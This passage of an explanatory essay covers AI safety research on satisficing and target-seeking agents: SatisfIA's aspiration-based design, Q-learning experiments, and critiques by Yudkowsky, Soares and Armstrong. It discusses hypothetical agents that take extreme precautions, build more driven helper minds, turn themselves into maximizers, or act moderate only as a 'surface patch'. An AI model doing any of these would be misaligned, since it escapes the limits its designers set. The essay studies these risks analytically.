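A homeostatic objective deals with the gamble more directly because it penalizes every miss. If the target is 100, an even chance of 0 or 200 averages 100, but either result misses by 100. If the penalty is the square of the miss, it is 10,000 for that gamble and 1 for a steady 99. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, this kind of penalty makes an animal refuse water it doesn't need. Specifying such a goal may not be enough, though, since the small language models in BioBlue could usually keep one quantity near its target but sometimes lost control when they had to manage two.

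### Why moderation is hard to learn

SatisfIA's guarantee requires accurate predictions. Earlier in the project, a researcher on a two-month internship tried to do without them by adapting Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error what total reward to expect from each action. An ordinary Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The simplest modified agent instead aims, at every step, for a value a fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest.

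λ doesn't reliably determine how much reward the agent ends up with. When the agent chose repeatedly among slot machines, its reward rose in proportion to λ, but in a boat-racing task the relationship looked quadratic. In one simple example the expected reward is 20λ², so an agent that aims halfway each time gets 5 out of a possible 20. The researcher then tried giving the agent an overall target and passing it forward from step to step. This showed promise with the slot machines but fell short in more complex tasks.

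Aiming for a particular amount requires better estimates than maximizing does. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 4 and 10, but the agent has so far learned values of 1, 2 and 5. A maximizer still picks the best action, because the order is right. An agent aiming for 4 might choose randomly between the last two, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, because its estimates then average 4, but it would get 8 on average.

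The agents in the experiments overshot in this way. Early in training, they underestimated what they would get and collected too much at the start of each attempt. Later they learned to avoid rewards towards the end to bring the total back down. Subtracting each reward from the remaining target was more stable than the more elaborate method of rescaling, but it can also fail. If an agent with a target of 10 gets 15 by luck, it then needs −5, which may be impossible.

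These were small experiments by someone new to reinforcement learning, so better methods might produce much better results. The project has since focused on agents that already have a good model of the world. It also assumes that designers write the decision procedure by hand, which rules out using a single large neural network for everything. That makes the guarantee hard to apply to today's language models, whose developers have no separate decision procedure to rewrite.

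### Extreme precautions, helpers and rising targets

An agent with a modest target may take extreme steps to be sure of reaching it, as the cauldron agent did when it built helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. SatisfIA's approach removes that incentive, because if the agent aspires to a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, a 99.99% chance would miss the target. But a plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron by flooding the building also meets that aspiration, so the agent still depends on its safety criteria to reject it.

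An agent that doesn't maximize may also be willing to create one that does. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lazy person who sees an easy way to build a much harder-working mind to do all her work. That mind could be dangerous even if she seemed harmless. They conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium", since such an AI might also cure its own laziness if that took little effort. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that an agent that wants at least a certain amount of something can easily get it by turning itself into a maximizer. People do something comparable when they take a stimulant to get through work they can't concentrate on.

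An agent that wants an exact number of paperclips, such as 32, has a reason not to build a machine that makes as many as possible, because the machine would overshoot. But the agent could still build a machine that keeps raising the probability that there are exactly 32. SatisfIA's researchers acknowledge that a full rule against maximizing would also have to forbid causing others to maximize, and they have left that for later.

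But indifference gives an agent no reason to build such a helper. A lazy agent would build one only if that were at least as easy as the alternatives. Building a mind more driven than oneself is also risky, because the agent would have to make sure the helper does what the agent wants, the same problem people face with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a smart enough agent could solve that problem. If so, a design that is safe at one level of ability could fail at a higher one without any change in the agent's preferences.

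Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to dislike overdoing things would produce only a "surface patch", an AI that talks and acts like a lazy person until developers push it hard enough to do something really difficult. Nobody has tested this prediction on the kind of system they have in mind. They also doubt that companies would try such training, since customers pay for agents that persist.

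The remaining objection is that the target may move. If a network learns its own target, more training can raise it, as Redwood fears, and a set point that follows whatever the agent last reached does not limit the agent. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, occasionally pushing the target up is enough to turn a satisficer into a maximizer. Specifying the decision procedure by hand prevents this drift, but people still choose the target. In SatisfIA's example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so it asks a robot to buy 26 minus the number left. With 15 left, the robot buys 11. But a company could give the same kind of agent a profit target and raise it after every good quarter.
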